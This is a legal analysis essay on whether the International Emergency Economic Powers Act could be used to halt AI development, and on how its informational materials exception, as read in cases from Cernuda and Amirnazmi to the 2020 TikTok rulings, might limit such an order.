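# Could the Informational Materials Exception and Code-as-Speech Doctrine Shield AI from an IEEPA Halt?

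## What does IEEPA allow, and what could limit its use to halt AI?

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 US statute, lets the president regulate or block transactions involving foreign interests after declaring a national emergency. Much of the American sanctions system is based on it. A president who wanted to stop some part of AI development quickly, without waiting for Congress, might also use it. Such a halt order could forbid a company to train, host or release a model.

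Two legal rules might limit the president's use of IEEPA to halt AI. The first is the informational materials exception, in which Congress denied the president IEEPA power over the import or export of "information or informational materials." The second is the code-as-speech doctrine, under which courts have treated some computer code as speech under the First Amendment. No court appears to have decided whether either rule protects AI, so lawyers have to reason from IEEPA's wording and from cases about older technology.

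Congress passed IEEPA to try to limit the president's emergency economic powers. During the First World War, it had passed the Trading with the Enemy Act, which gave the president control over dealings with enemy countries. In the 1930s, Congress extended that act to peacetime emergencies and to domestic as well as international transactions. Casey, Rennack and Elsea (2024), in *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act*, report that congressional committees later found that the country had been in a state of emergency for more than 40 years. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which governs how a president declares an emergency, and a year later with IEEPA, which lets the president use the peacetime economic powers only where there is a foreign connection.

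### How an IEEPA order works

The president first has to identify an "unusual and extraordinary" threat to national security, foreign policy or the economy that has its source "in whole or substantial part outside the United States". This wording comes from *International Emergency Economic Powers*, the text of the Act published by the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which administers most IEEPA sanctions.

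Next the president declares a national emergency about that threat, notifies Congress and publishes the declaration. No agency has to investigate or find facts first, which makes IEEPA quicker to use than the main tariff statutes, as the Congressional Research Service pointed out in *Legal Authority for the President to Impose Tariffs* (2025). The emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, which can be done any number of times. Congress can end it early only by a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Casey and colleagues counted 77 emergencies that had invoked IEEPA as of September 2025, 46 of them still in effect. The oldest of those dates from the Iranian hostage crisis of 1979.

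The president may act only after meeting those requirements. Section 1702(a)(1)(B) then allows the president to "investigate, block during the pendency of an investigation, regulate ...", and also to "nullify, void, prevent or prohibit". These powers cover dealings that include the holding, use, transfer, importation and exportation of property "in which any foreign country or a national thereof has any interest". Either the property or the person dealing in it must fall under US jurisdiction. An order may forbid something in general and permit it case by case through licences. The Act allows the president to take ownership of property only during armed hostilities or after a foreign attack. Anyone who wilfully breaks an order risks a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison.

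The sanctions connected with the International Criminal Court are a recent example. In February 2025 President Trump declared that the court's efforts to prosecute citizens of the United States and its allies were an unusual and extraordinary threat, and he authorised sanctions on foreigners who assisted them. That July the secretary of state designated Francesca Albanese, an Italian legal scholar and United Nations rapporteur who had urged the court to pursue Israeli leaders and American companies. OFAC added her to its sanctions list, and Americans then risked prosecution for giving her money, goods or services. She lost her American bank account and several European banks turned her away, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia recounted in *L.C. v. Trump* (2026). The ban applied to people who might deal with her, and an order against an AI developer could likewise cut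 it off from its cloud provider, chip suppliers and paying customers.

Judges rarely second-guess a president's declaration of an emergency. The law firm WilmerHale, in *Limits of IEEPA's Designation Authority*, cites a challenge to President Reagan's 1985 emergency over Nicaragua, in which the court concluded that it could not assess the threat without making foreign policy itself. They more readily review what a president does under the declaration. In 1975 an appeals court, ruling on a tariff that the Nixon administration had defended under the Trading with the Enemy Act, wrote that courts "will not hesitate to review the actions taken in response". A developer fighting a halt order would therefore gain little by arguing that AI is no emergency, and would do better to argue that the order covers property, actions or subjects that Congress never gave the president power over.

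### What an order could stop, and the foreign link it needs

An AI developer trains a model by running a learning program over large amounts of data on specialised chips, which it buys or rents from a cloud computing company. Training produces a very large set of numbers, the model weights, which make up the working model together with the software that runs them. The developer stores the weights on servers and can either publish them or keep them and sell hosted access. If it publishes them, anyone with enough computing power can run a copy, as Rozenshtein explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). With hosted access, users send prompts and receive outputs while the weights stay on the provider's machines. A halt order could target the payments for chips and cloud time, the training run, the storage or publication of the weights, or the hosted service.

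In his 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, President Biden invoked IEEPA in directing the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies verify their foreign customers. The department's proposed rule of January 2024 would also have made those companies report any foreign deal that could lead to the training of an advanced model usable for malicious cyber activity. Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024), in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, trace the legal basis to an emergency that President Obama declared in 2015 over foreign cyberattacks. An existing emergency can therefore sometimes support a new AI measure. But the Act requires a fresh declaration for any new threat, so an order premised on the dangers of AI in general would probably need its own.

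Bullock and colleagues also sketch measures closer to a halt. The government could forbid American laboratories to sell subscriptions abroad until their models pass a safety evaluation, or could set conditions on foreign companies that want to sell models in the United States. Both measures involve a foreign buyer or seller, so the foreign interest is easy to find. (The June 2026 order that led Anthropic to withdraw two models came from the Commerce Department under its export control powers, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), and not under IEEPA.)

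IEEPA is much harder to apply to AI work that stays inside the United States. The Act requires a threat with a foreign source and, separately, a foreign interest in the property. Foreign cyberattacks might justify declaring an emergency, but they would not give any foreigner an interest in a data centre in Texas.

The government's best argument would rest on the phrase "any interest". A large developer may well have foreign shareholders, lenders or customers, and officials could try to trace an interest in its chips or weights to one of them. They could also point out that OFAC has blocked organisations based in the United States. WilmerHale cites the Holy Land Foundation, which a court found to have ample financial connections with Hamas, and Al Haramain, which a court described as something like a branch office of a global network. A developer would reply that those charities were working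 with sanctioned foreign groups, and that owning some of a company's shares is a far weaker link. If any foreign shareholder were enough, almost every large company would meet the foreign-interest requirement.

Few recent cases help settle this question. Speakers at a panel summarised in Brookings's *IEEPA and its limits* said the government has rarely used sanctions against Americans since courts began applying search-and-seizure rules to such sanctions.

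### What the tariff ruling decided

On 20 February 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court gave its fullest reading of IEEPA's verbs in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, holding by six votes to three that "IEEPA does not authorize the President to impose tariffs". President Trump had begun using the Act a year earlier to put tariffs on imports, eventually from almost all of the country's trading partners. He relied on the words "regulate" and "importation" in section 1702(a)(1)(B).

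Chief Justice Roberts wrote for the majority that the ordinary meaning of "regulate" does not include taxing, and that Congress names taxes expressly when it delegates the power to levy them. He also wrote that each of the nine verbs in the provision covers something a president might do in "sanctioning foreign actors or controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce", and that none includes the power to raise revenue. The majority rejected the government's argument that a power to prohibit imports must include the milder power to tax them, reasoning that tariffs differ from the Act's other tools in kind, not in degree.

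This ruling probably doesn't help an AI developer much. A halt order would prevent or prohibit activity without raising money, and the majority's own examples of what the Act allows were blocking imports and prohibiting transactions. The justices also declined to set out the "metes and bounds" of the power to regulate imports. The most useful words for a developer may be "engaged in foreign commerce", because they do not obviously cover an order to stop a training run that involves no foreign party. The developer's lawyers would quote that phrase, although it was a description and not a holding.

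The six justices in the majority disagreed over whether to rely on the major questions doctrine, under which the executive needs clear authorisation from Congress before it claims a power of extraordinary economic or political significance. Roberts relied on it in a part of his opinion that only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined. *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that this part does not bind other courts. Justice Kagan, joined by Justices Sotomayor and Jackson, thought the ordinary reading of the text was enough. She multiplied the statute's nine verbs by the eleven kinds of dealing they govern to get 99 possible actions, and observed that, apart from the one in dispute, none involves raising revenue. She also cited a 1977 Senate report that described the power as one over property transactions "where a foreign interest is involved".

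An order that shut down training at American companies would be a new use of IEEPA with very large economic effects, so Roberts and the two justices who joined him might well demand clear authorisation for it. They might not, because Roberts said the doctrine applied with particular force to tariffs, which belong to Congress's taxing power, and he left open how it treats "other powers that implicate foreign affairs". The three dissenters, led by Justice Kavanaugh, read IEEPA's verbs broadly enough to include tariffs and would presumably be the most receptive to a halt order.

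My best reading of the votes would be too neat if it turned this into a prediction, but the direction is fairly clear.

A majority of the Court will read IEEPA's verbs in context and will not interpret one of them to grant a power unlike those granted by the rest. That reading is little obstacle to a ban on a foreign transaction, but it is a more serious obstacle to an order aimed at purely domestic work.

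### A limit in the statute and a limit in the Constitution

Section 1702(b) puts some subjects outside the president's IEEPA power, even when the foreign interest is clear and the action is of a type the statute authorizes. These include informational materials, humanitarian donations, ordinary travel, and personal communications that transfer nothing of value. Bullock and colleagues considered it unclear whether sending model weights abroad would fall under any of these exceptions.

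The informational materials exception limits the authority that IEEPA gives the president. If model weights are informational materials, an IEEPA order against exporting them is unauthorised unless one of the exception's own carve-outs applies. A court can reach that result by interpreting the Act, without deciding what the Constitution protects or weighing the danger of the model against the developer's rights. However, Congress can amend the exception, and the president may find another statute that lacks one.

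The First Amendment limits both Congress and the president, so the government can't avoid it by passing a new statute or using a different existing one. But a First Amendment challenge is harder to win. The developer has to show that the activity counts as speech, and even then a court may uphold the order if the government's reasons are strong enough and the restriction is suitably tailored.

Litigants can raise statutory and First Amendment claims in the same case. Albanese's husband and daughter sought a preliminary injunction against her designation on both IEEPA and First Amendment grounds, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia granted their motion in May 2026. A company facing a halt order would probably plead both, with the statutory claim first, because a court that accepts it can avoid deciding the constitutional claim.

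## What does the informational materials exception protect?

A developer that invokes the informational materials exception will rely on section 1702(b)(3) and its introductory words, which bar the president from using IEEPA to "regulate or prohibit, directly or indirectly," the importation or exportation of "any information or informational materials". The provision lists examples, including publications, films, posters, compact disks, artworks and news wire feeds. Its closing words exclude some export-controlled items.

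The exception covers "importation" and "exportation," so it protects the movement of information across a border, to or from any country, including one under a full embargo, but not purely domestic activity. A printer in Ohio who sells a book to a customer in Ohio imports and exports nothing. If the president tried to block that sale under IEEPA, the exception would not protect it, and the printer would have to rely on IEEPA's separate requirement of a foreign interest in the property.

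The phrase "whether commercial or otherwise" means that the exception covers materials that are sold. The exception for personal communications is narrower in this respect, because it covers only those that transfer nothing of value. Congress also added "regardless of format or medium of transmission", so a file sent over the internet can qualify, as a printed book can. The list of examples begins with "including but not limited to", so the exception can also cover kinds of material that Congress didn't name. But Congress didn't define the term, so courts and agencies have had to work out what an unlisted item must have in common with a film or a news feed.

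"Directly or indirectly" is the hardest phrase to interpret. A government can stop people from buying books without banning the books themselves, for example by forbidding banks to handle the payment. Congress plainly meant to prevent at least that. But almost any sanction on a foreign country makes it somewhat harder to trade information with people there, and courts have not read "indirectly" to forbid every such sanction.

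### How the Berman Amendment came about

When Congress passed IEEPA in 1977, it protected personal communications but not books, films or other published material, as Casey and colleagues note. The government could restrict published material as part of a wider embargo, and courts let it. In 1968 the federal appeals court in New York upheld a ban on importing such material from China, North Korea and North Vietnam. The judges reasoned that the effect on the flow of ideas was incidental to the real purpose, which was to keep dollars from hostile countries. The Third Circuit, in *United States v. Amirnazmi* (2011), wrote that this line of reasoning held sway until 1988. (The Third Circuit is the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware.)

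The Treasury's Cuba regulations nominally allowed Americans to import Cuban publications, but the importer had to pay into a blocked account in the United States that the Cuban seller could not draw on. In *Walsh v. Brady* (1991), the D.C. Circuit described this as a ban in reality. Officials also seized several shipments of magazines and books from embargoed countries. In *Kalantari v. NITV, Inc.* (2003), the Ninth Circuit cited accounts that trace the 1988 amendment to those seizures and to the payment rules for Cuba.

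Representative Howard Berman introduced the amendment, and Congress passed it as part of a large trade bill. The amendment added the same text to IEEPA and to the Trading with the Enemy Act, the older statute that still authorized the Cuban embargo. Rulings about Cuban posters and paintings are therefore also relevant to IEEPA.

The legislative record behind the 1988 amendment is short. In a 1987 report, the House Foreign Affairs Committee cited a principle that the American Bar Association had approved two years earlier: the government should not prohibit imports of ideas and information whose circulation the First Amendment protects. The committee wrote that the principle applied equally to exports. But in the same report it described the provisions as codifying current practice in the embargoes on Nicaragua and Libya, a much more modest aim. Importers have relied on the principle in court,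 and the government on the remark about current practice.

### Paintings, live broadcasts and the 1994 amendment

OFAC rewrote its regulations in February 1989, less than six months after the amendment became law. It limited the exception to information in tangible form and expressly excluded telecommunications transmissions. It also kept control over material unfinished at the time of a deal and over substantive or artistic changes to finished material.

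Three months later, customs agents searched the home and office of Ramon Cernuda, an officer of the Cuban Museum in Miami, and took about 200 paintings that appeared to come from Cuba. The museum was in a bitter local dispute over exhibiting and auctioning work by artists who had not renounced Fidel Castro. Cernuda asked a court to order the paintings' return. The government argued that original art is merely aesthetic and so is not "informational". It also cited a letter in which an OFAC official had declined to treat artworks as publications.

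In *Cernuda v. Heavey* (1989), the Southern District of Florida ordered the government to return the paintings. The judge acknowledged that OFAC's views deserved great deference but found the letter "nonsensical", because nobody had argued that a painting is a publication. The museum's opponents had helped show that the art conveyed information. One of them had bought a painting at auction and set fire to it, calling this an act of revulsion against Marxist-Leninist propaganda. The judge reasoned that propaganda is still information even if it is skewed.

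The judge also thought that the words "informational materials" had an "obvious First Amendment orientation", and the government had conceded that the First Amendment protects art. If the paintings were informational materials, the judge added, the government could not regulate their exhibition or auction. The protection therefore covers some activity after import, since officials could not let the paintings in and then forbid their sale in Miami because they were Cuban. But it still requires an import to have taken place.

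A New York judge read the amendment more narrowly the next year. Capital Cities/ABC had bought the exclusive rights to televise the 1991 Pan American Games from Havana for $8.7 million, three quarters of which would go to the Cuban organiser. OFAC refused to license the deal as long as a substantial sum would reach Cuba, and the Southern District of New York upheld the refusal in *Capital Cities/ABC, Inc. v. Brady* (1990). According to the Third Circuit's later summary, the judge found that the amendment had several reasonable readings and deferred to OFAC's view that it did not cover intangible things such as a broadcast signal. The judge thought the legislative history showed "at best, a general purpose to foster the exchange of ideas across national borders."

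Congress settled both disputes in 1994 with the Free Trade in Ideas Act. The Act added "artworks" to the list of examples, which confirmed the result in *Cernuda*, and added the words about format and medium, which removed the main ground for the decision in *Capital Cities*. *OFAC Signals Policy Change on Holding Conferences with Sanctioned Speakers* (2024), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, lists television broadcasts among the materials the exception now covers. OFAC might still block ABC's deal today, because the company was paying for coverage of games that had not yet taken place and OFAC kept its restriction on unfinished material.

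### Payments, travel and copyright

Even when material clearly qualifies for the exception, trading in it can require other transactions, such as paying suppliers, traveling and acquiring rights. Daniel Walsh, who imported political posters under the name Liberation Graphics, wanted to visit Cuba to look at posters, check the quality of paper and printing, and negotiate with artists in person. OFAC agreed that he could pay for the posters and their packing, insurance and shipping, but it would not let him pay for the trip. Walsh pointed out that he could in theory buy a million dollars' worth of posters but could not spend $300 on a trip to choose them. He argued that a rule that significantly burdens trade in informational materials regulates that trade "indirectly".

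The D.C. Circuit rejected Walsh's argument. The judges imagined Cuba requiring every poster importer to fly on a state airline, pay the government a large fee and buy a quantity of unrelated goods. On Walsh's reading, the United States would have to allow all of these payments, because each would be a necessary step in importing posters. The judges did not think Congress had clearly decided the question, so they accepted OFAC's line between import costs and travel costs as reasonable.

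For IEEPA, the reasoning about "indirectly" in *Walsh* matters more than the holding on travel, because IEEPA now has a separate exception for ordinary travel. The government can cite that reasoning whenever it defends a general restriction on some other activity that incidentally makes trade in information harder.

*Kalantari* reached the opposite result on a different kind of transaction. Masood Kalantari, who promoted Iranian cultural events in the United States, had bought the North American rights to three Farsi-language films from their Iranian owners. He paid a $10,000 deposit and promised half of the net profits for two of them. When NITV, a California broadcaster, allegedly showed the films without permission, Kalantari sued for copyright infringement. NITV argued that the Iran embargo had made his purchase unlawful and that he therefore held no copyright. The trial judge agreed,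 but the Ninth Circuit reversed.

The appeals judges found that the text plainly allows an American to pay Iranians for an imported film, since "commercial" refers to buying and selling. For the transfer of copyright, they relied mainly on OFAC's regulations, which authorised Iranians to register copyrights in the United States and allowed transactions ordinarily incident to that. They also considered that OFAC had banned royalty payments to people in Iran in April 1999 and dropped the ban that November. The members of Congress who negotiated the final text of the 1994 amendment had also written that the exception already covered "transactions incident" to importing or exporting information. But the films were complete when Kalantari bought them, and OFAC was not a party to the case, so the court did not have to decide whether OFAC could exclude unfinished work.

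### OFAC's fully-created rule

OFAC still excludes works that are not fully created from the exception. Its current Iran regulations contain a typical version of this "fully-created rule" in 31 C.F.R. 560.210(c), which FindLaw reproduces as it stood in January 2025. The first paragraph repeats the statutory exception. Under the second, the exception does not cover anything "not fully created and in existence at the date of the transactions", substantive or artistic alterations, or marketing and business consulting services.

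OFAC still forbids advance payments for unfinished work and any service that helps create, produce or market informational materials. It makes an exception for prepaid subscriptions to widely circulated periodicals. Going by this paragraph alone, an American publisher could buy a finished novel from an author in Tehran but could not pay the author an advance for the next one.

Under a third paragraph, the exemption does not cover transactions incident to exporting software that is subject to the Commerce Department's export regulations. It also does not cover goods or technology for transmitting data, or the sale or lease of transmission capacity such as a satellite link. A news agency's reports could therefore be exempt even though the satellite capacity that carries them to Iran is not.

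The rule's strictness depends a good deal on how OFAC applies it. In September 2003, OFAC ruled that an American publisher who reordered paragraphs or corrected the grammar in an Iranian manuscript might be producing an altered or enhanced work. Publishers asked for a meeting, and in April 2004 OFAC decided that style and copy editing was exempt. That July it allowed newspapers to make substantive edits to articles by Iranian authors, and in December it issued a general licence for the ordinary business of publishing. The Third Circuit, which recounts this sequence in *Amirnazmi*, took it as evidence that OFAC is willing to consult. It is also evidence that OFAC has had trouble distinguishing between finishing a work and altering it.

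Two more rulings from 2003 deal with electronic information. In its February *Guidance on Informational Materials*, OFAC exempted access to a database whose search function only searched and sorted exempt information. The exemption did not cover technical support or other products sold with the database. In December, OFAC distinguished basic information from services that go "beyond the mere dissemination of information in-being".

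The Justice Department has since adopted the rule for its own restrictions on foreign access to sensitive data about Americans. The eCFR's *Information or informational materials*, an online text of that regulation, also limits the term to "expressive material" and excludes technical or functional data. Neither limit appears in section 1702(b)(3).

The government can argue from the text that nobody can import or export a thing that does not exist, but this supports only part of the fully-created rule. A publisher who pays an advance is arranging to import a manuscript that will exist by the time it crosses the border. The exception's phrase "directly or indirectly" seems to cover a ban on that kind of arrangement. News wire feeds, one of the examples Congress added in 1994, are also a problem for OFAC, because subscribers pay for reports that nobody has written yet.

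Both sides can also cite the 1994 legislative record. The conference committee complained that the Treasury had "narrowly and restrictively interpreted the language in ways not originally intended". But it also said the new amendment was "only intended to address some of those restrictive interpretations", such as those limiting the types of information and the medium of transmission.

The government infers that Congress knew about the fully-created rule, which had been in the regulations for five years, and chose to leave it in place. A challenger would answer that the committee called OFAC's readings too narrow and said it was correcting only some of them, which does not mean it approved of the rest. The committee passages that courts have quoted do not mention the fully-created rule. The record shows that Congress declined to overturn the rule, but it is weak evidence that Congress agreed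 with it.

### *Amirnazmi* and software for a single customer

*United States v. Amirnazmi* is the closest of these rulings to AI because it concerned software. Ali Amirnazmi, a chemical engineer with American and Iranian citizenship, ran a company whose main product was a program called ChemPlan. ChemPlan included a database of chemical processes that combined public information with his own analysis. Customers could also use it for planning, by changing inputs such as market prices to see what production would cost and whether a new project was feasible.

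In 1997 Amirnazmi sold a ChemPlan subscription to Iran's state-owned National Petrochemical Company for $64,000. He sold it an update the next year for $18,000, and in 2008 he signed a new $270,000 licence. He offered several times to adapt the program to the company's needs, and he signed preliminary agreements with another Iranian company to supply technology for chemical plants. A jury convicted him of violating IEEPA, making false statements and bank fraud, and he received a four-year sentence.

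Amirnazmi argued that ChemPlan conveyed prices and scientific information and that the exception therefore protected its sale. The trial judge left the question to the jury and instructed it that the government had to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the exception did not apply. The jurors gave no reasons for their verdict. They may have thought that ChemPlan was not informational material, or that it was informational material but not "fully created".

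The Third Circuit upheld the convictions because a reasonable jury could have found that ChemPlan was not fully created. It assumed, without deciding, that a program like this could count as informational material. In a footnote, the court added that OFAC has consistently treated software differently from other informational materials. The government will quote that footnote in any dispute over AI, but the court did not hold that software falls outside the exception.

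The judges treated ChemPlan as unfinished even though customers had used it for years. They relied on Amirnazmi's own promotion of the program as dynamic, a technician's testimony that each package was "specifically tailored to the end user", and the offers to customise it for the Iranian company. They concluded that OFAC may regulate informational materials custom-made for a particular buyer, but not the sale of prefabricated or mass-produced ones.

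The tailoring is the stronger part of that reasoning. If being dynamic were enough to make a program unfinished, an ordinary spreadsheet would be unfinished too, because it produces new results whenever someone enters new figures. The trial judge had mentioned both features, including the customised reports that users could generate from their own data. The appeals court did not say whether a program that is identical for every buyer would lose protection merely because its users generate new material with it.

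Amirnazmi also challenged the fully-created rule itself, arguing that OFAC could not use a regulation to reclaim power that Congress had denied the president. The Third Circuit held that the rule was a permissible interpretation of the statute. It relied heavily on the events of 1994, inferring that Congress accepted the part of OFAC's regulation it left unchanged. It also thought the rule struck a sensible balance between encouraging the exchange of information and denying support to hostile governments.

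Amirnazmi's remaining argument was that the rule was too vague to support a conviction because nobody can tell when a work is "fully created". The court replied that a business can ask OFAC, and that Amirnazmi had called the agency without explaining what ChemPlan did. He raised no First Amendment claim, so the court left open whether the Constitution would have protected the sale.

The exception has done little to help other criminal defendants either. Casey and colleagues describe *United States v. Griffith*, in which the government prosecuted a man who had spoken about cryptocurrency at a conference in North Korea. The court held in 2021 that a jury could decide whether the talk was part of a conspiracy to help the country evade sanctions.

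### What *Loper Bright* changes

*Capital Cities*, *Walsh* and *Amirnazmi* all rest on *Chevron* deference, which the Supreme Court established in 1984. If a statute was ambiguous, a court had to accept the responsible agency's reasonable interpretation even if it thought another reading was better, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *Congressional Court Watcher*. The judges in these three cases therefore asked whether OFAC's reading was reasonable, without having to decide whether it was the best one.

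In June 2024 the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges must now find the best reading of a statute themselves, though they may still give an agency's view some weight. This does not weaken *Cernuda*, because OFAC lost that case even with deference. *Kalantari* is also largely unaffected, because the Ninth Circuit relied on the text and on regulations whose validity nobody in the case disputed.

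*Loper Bright* does not automatically overturn the older rulings in OFAC's favour. The Supreme Court wrote in that case that earlier decisions upholding particular agency actions keep the ordinary force of precedent, even where they relied on *Chevron*. Casemine, a legal research service, reports that in August 2025 the Third Circuit reconsidered two of its earlier readings of a citizenship statute in light of *Loper Bright* and reaffirmed both.

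Trial judges in Philadelphia would probably still have to follow *Amirnazmi*, but those in California, where several leading AI companies have their headquarters, would not. The relevant appeals ruling there is *Kalantari*, in which the Ninth Circuit quoted the fully-created rule without deciding whether it was valid.

The government would still have serious arguments for the rule if a court looked at it afresh. OFAC adopted the rule within months of the 1988 amendment and has kept it since, and under *Loper Bright* courts can give extra weight to an early and consistent interpretation. The government could also argue that section 1704 of IEEPA, which lets the president issue regulations that define terms, is the kind of express delegation that *Loper Bright* requires courts to respect. The Third Circuit upheld a pension agency's regulations in a dispute over such a delegation in September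 2025, according to the Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Third Circuit Upholds PBGC Relief-Fund Asset Regulations Under Loper Bright* (2025).

But section 1704 covers regulations needed to exercise the powers that IEEPA grants, and the exception describes a power that IEEPA withholds. It would be strange if the president could narrow that limit by redefining its terms. Walsh made a related argument in 1991, that courts should not defer to an agency's reading of a clause that restricts the agency. The D.C. Circuit rejected it by applying *Chevron*, which the Supreme Court overruled in 2024, so the argument is worth making again.

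Congress has repeatedly written the Iran sanctions into statute, which gives the government some further support that it would not have for a new order about AI.

Courts would probably still uphold the part of the rule that *Amirnazmi* applied, which covers custom work for a sanctioned customer. Such work is hard to distinguish from ordinary consulting, and Congress did not exempt services as such. OFAC would have more difficulty defending the rule's broadest application, which removes protection from any material that did not exist when the parties made their deal. Judges in the 2020 TikTok litigation criticised the rule even while *Chevron* was still law.

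## When does an order aimed at companies regulate information indirectly?

A government can shut down a digital service without giving its users any orders, by forbidding other companies to host the service, carry its traffic or offer its app for download. In 2020 the Trump administration tried to do this to TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, under IEEPA. Two federal trial courts stopped it, largely because IEEPA does not let the president regulate information, even "indirectly". An order that cut an AI company off from its cloud provider would work in much the same way, so the TikTok cases are the closest precedent for a halt.

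### The five prohibitions

In May 2019 President Trump declared an emergency over foreign adversaries' exploitation of American communications technology. In August 2020 he used that emergency against TikTok, which had over 100 million American users, and its Beijing-based owner, ByteDance. He said the Chinese Communist Party might obtain data about Americans, such as their locations and browsing histories, and might use the app for censorship and disinformation. He gave the Commerce Department 45 days to decide which dealings with ByteDance to forbid. In a separate order, he told ByteDance to sell TikTok's American operations by 12 November.

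Commerce published its list in the Federal Register as *Identification of Prohibited Transactions To Implement Executive Order 13942* (2020). It forbade companies to deal with ByteDance in five ways:

- distributing or maintaining the app, its code or its updates through an app store;
- hosting the service on their computers;
- providing content delivery, which means keeping copies of material on servers in many places so that it reaches users faster;
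- providing internet transit or peering, the arrangements by which networks carry each other's traffic;
- using the app's code, functions or services in other software.

The app-store ban was due to start on 27 September and the other prohibitions on 12 November. They all applied only to "business-to-business transactions", and Commerce expressly exempted the exchange of information among TikTok's users, so nobody would break the law by posting or watching a video. But a government lawyer told one court that the November measures would "actually prevent users from using the app".

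The government argued that it had regulated only commercial dealings between companies. In his first ruling in *TikTok Inc. v. Trump* (2020), Judge Carl Nichols of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rejected this argument on 27 September, hours before the app-store ban was due to start. He noted that the informational materials exception covers "commercial" trade in information. If a rule about business dealings could never count as regulating information, Congress would have had no reason to include the word "commercial". He also compared TikTok to a news wire, one of the examples in the statute, because both exist mainly to transmit information. He blocked only the app-store ban, since the other four measures were not due to start for another six weeks.

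### *Marland* and the effect on users

Three people who earned money from TikTok videos brought a separate case, *Marland v. Trump* (2020), in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania. Each had between 1.8 million and 2.7 million followers, and one had earned $12,000 for a video promoting chewing gum. On 30 October Judge Wendy Beetlestone blocked all five prohibitions nationwide.

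Judge Beetlestone concluded that the ban regulated the exchange of informational materials, at least indirectly. TikTok videos clearly qualified as such materials because they resemble the films, artworks and news feeds that Congress listed. After 12 November, the ban would stop more than 100 million Americans from exchanging videos on the app with each other or with over 600 million users abroad, an effect the judge called "in no way tangential".

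The word "tangential" comes from *Walsh v. Brady*, in which the D.C. Circuit let OFAC treat travel to Cuba as too tangential to importing posters for the exception to cover it. Judge Beetlestone acknowledged that it may sometimes be hard to tell a tangential effect from an indirect regulation. But TikTok exists so that people can exchange material, and the ban would have stopped that exchange.

The government argued that a rule violates the exception only if information is its "intended object". The judge replied that Congress had rejected this reading in 1988, when it stopped letting the government excuse restrictions on information as incidental to a commercial purpose. If a commercial purpose were still a complete defence, the word "indirectly" would have very little effect.

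The government also warned that a ruling for the users would create an "IEEPA-free zone" and make it impossible to freeze assets effectively. Judge Beetlestone answered that Congress had created such a zone on purpose. In her view, the president could still freeze a company's assets if the burden on information was slight enough.

A footnote in the opinion also suggests that a rule applying to every company might fare better, although Judge Beetlestone did not have to decide that. The government had cited *Arcara v. Cloud Books*, a 1986 case in which the Supreme Court allowed officials to close an adult bookstore under a general law against prostitution. The judge distinguished that case because Commerce's list named a single app.

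### Judge Nichols and the government's stated goals

In his second ruling in *TikTok Inc. v. Trump*, on 7 December 2020, Judge Nichols blocked the remaining prohibitions. He reached the same result as Judge Beetlestone using a different test, but he sided with the government on one important point.

That point was whether purpose matters. Judge Nichols reasoned that anyone who regulates or prohibits must be trying to control something, which he called the object of the regulation. "Directly" and "indirectly" describe how the regulator controls that object. On his reading, the exception forbids a rule meant to control information, even if it works by controlling something else, such as payments. If the rule has a different object and burdens information only incidentally, the president may impose it.

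The statute doesn't specify how to identify a rule's object, so Judge Nichols took a method from *Walsh*. In that case, the D.C. Circuit looked at the stated goals of the Cuba embargo, which were to deprive Cuba of hard currency and to make a political statement against its government, and neither goal concerned posters. The court also gave the old rule on blocked bank accounts as an example of unlawful indirect regulation. That rule controlled how Americans paid, but officials had written it specifically for imports of informational materials.

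Judge Nichols therefore looked for the government's goals in the president's order and in the memorandum the commerce secretary had relied on. The goals in both were to keep Americans' data from China and to stop Chinese propaganda from spreading in the United States.

Propaganda is information, so the second goal was enough to defeat the ban. The data goal did not save the ban either, because officials had written in the memorandum that the data at risk included "text, images, video, and audio", which China might use to train facial and voice recognition systems. They had in effect included TikTok's videos among the things they wanted to keep from crossing the border.

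The government relied on a passage near the end of the memorandum, where officials said the objective was to prevent the collection of user data and noted that the measures did not directly prohibit anyone from using the app. Judge Nichols replied that mentioning one goal at the end did not eliminate the other. He also thought that the emphasis on business dealings described only the government's means.

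The government did not dispute that TikTok's content was informational material or that much of it crossed borders, but argued that banning a medium of transmission does not necessarily regulate the information it carries. Judge Nichols partly agreed, using the *New York Times* as an example. If officials closed the newspaper for smuggling drugs with its papers, they might not be regulating the news. They would be if they closed it to keep out Russian propaganda, even if they did so only by forbidding banks, ink suppliers and internet hosts to do business with it.

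He gave a similar answer about a 2014 provision that lets the president use IEEPA against economic espionage in cyberspace. Fighting espionage is a permissible goal, but an order with that goal can still violate the exception if it also aims at informational materials.

### Where the two tests would disagree

TikTok won under both tests because the ban would have ended the exchange of videos on the app and because officials had written that they wanted to control some of that material. The tests would lead to different results if only one of these were true.

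Suppose the president froze the assets of a foreign conglomerate because it sold missile parts, and its newspaper had to close. Readers would have a good argument under *Marland*, because they could no longer get the paper. They would have little chance under Judge Nichols's test unless the newspaper was part of the reason for the freeze. Now suppose the president disliked foreign propaganda and made banks complete an extra form for every subscription to a foreign magazine. If hardly anyone cancelled, a judge applying *Marland* might call the effect tangential. Judge Nichols would presumably strike the rule down because of its purpose.

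The government can plan around the stated-purpose test more easily. Officials who know about it can leave propaganda out of their documents and describe a narrower concern. The government tried something similar on appeal, now arguing that the ban was aimed at metadata, such as location and browsing histories, and not at what users said to each other. Two sanctions lawyers, Jeydel and Egan (2021), quote the brief in *An "IEEPA-Free Zone" for TikTok and other Chinese Mobile Applications?* The argument might still have failed, because the exception covers "any information" and TikTok could have answered that a browsing history is information too.

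*Walsh* also supports the stated-purpose test less than it may seem to. The D.C. Circuit considered the embargo's goals when deciding whether OFAC's position was reasonable, but it did not say that stated goals settle every case. Judge Nichols had read *Walsh* more broadly in his September opinion, where he rejected the government's claim that the exception bars only measures targeting informational materials and wrote of the ban's "purpose and effect."

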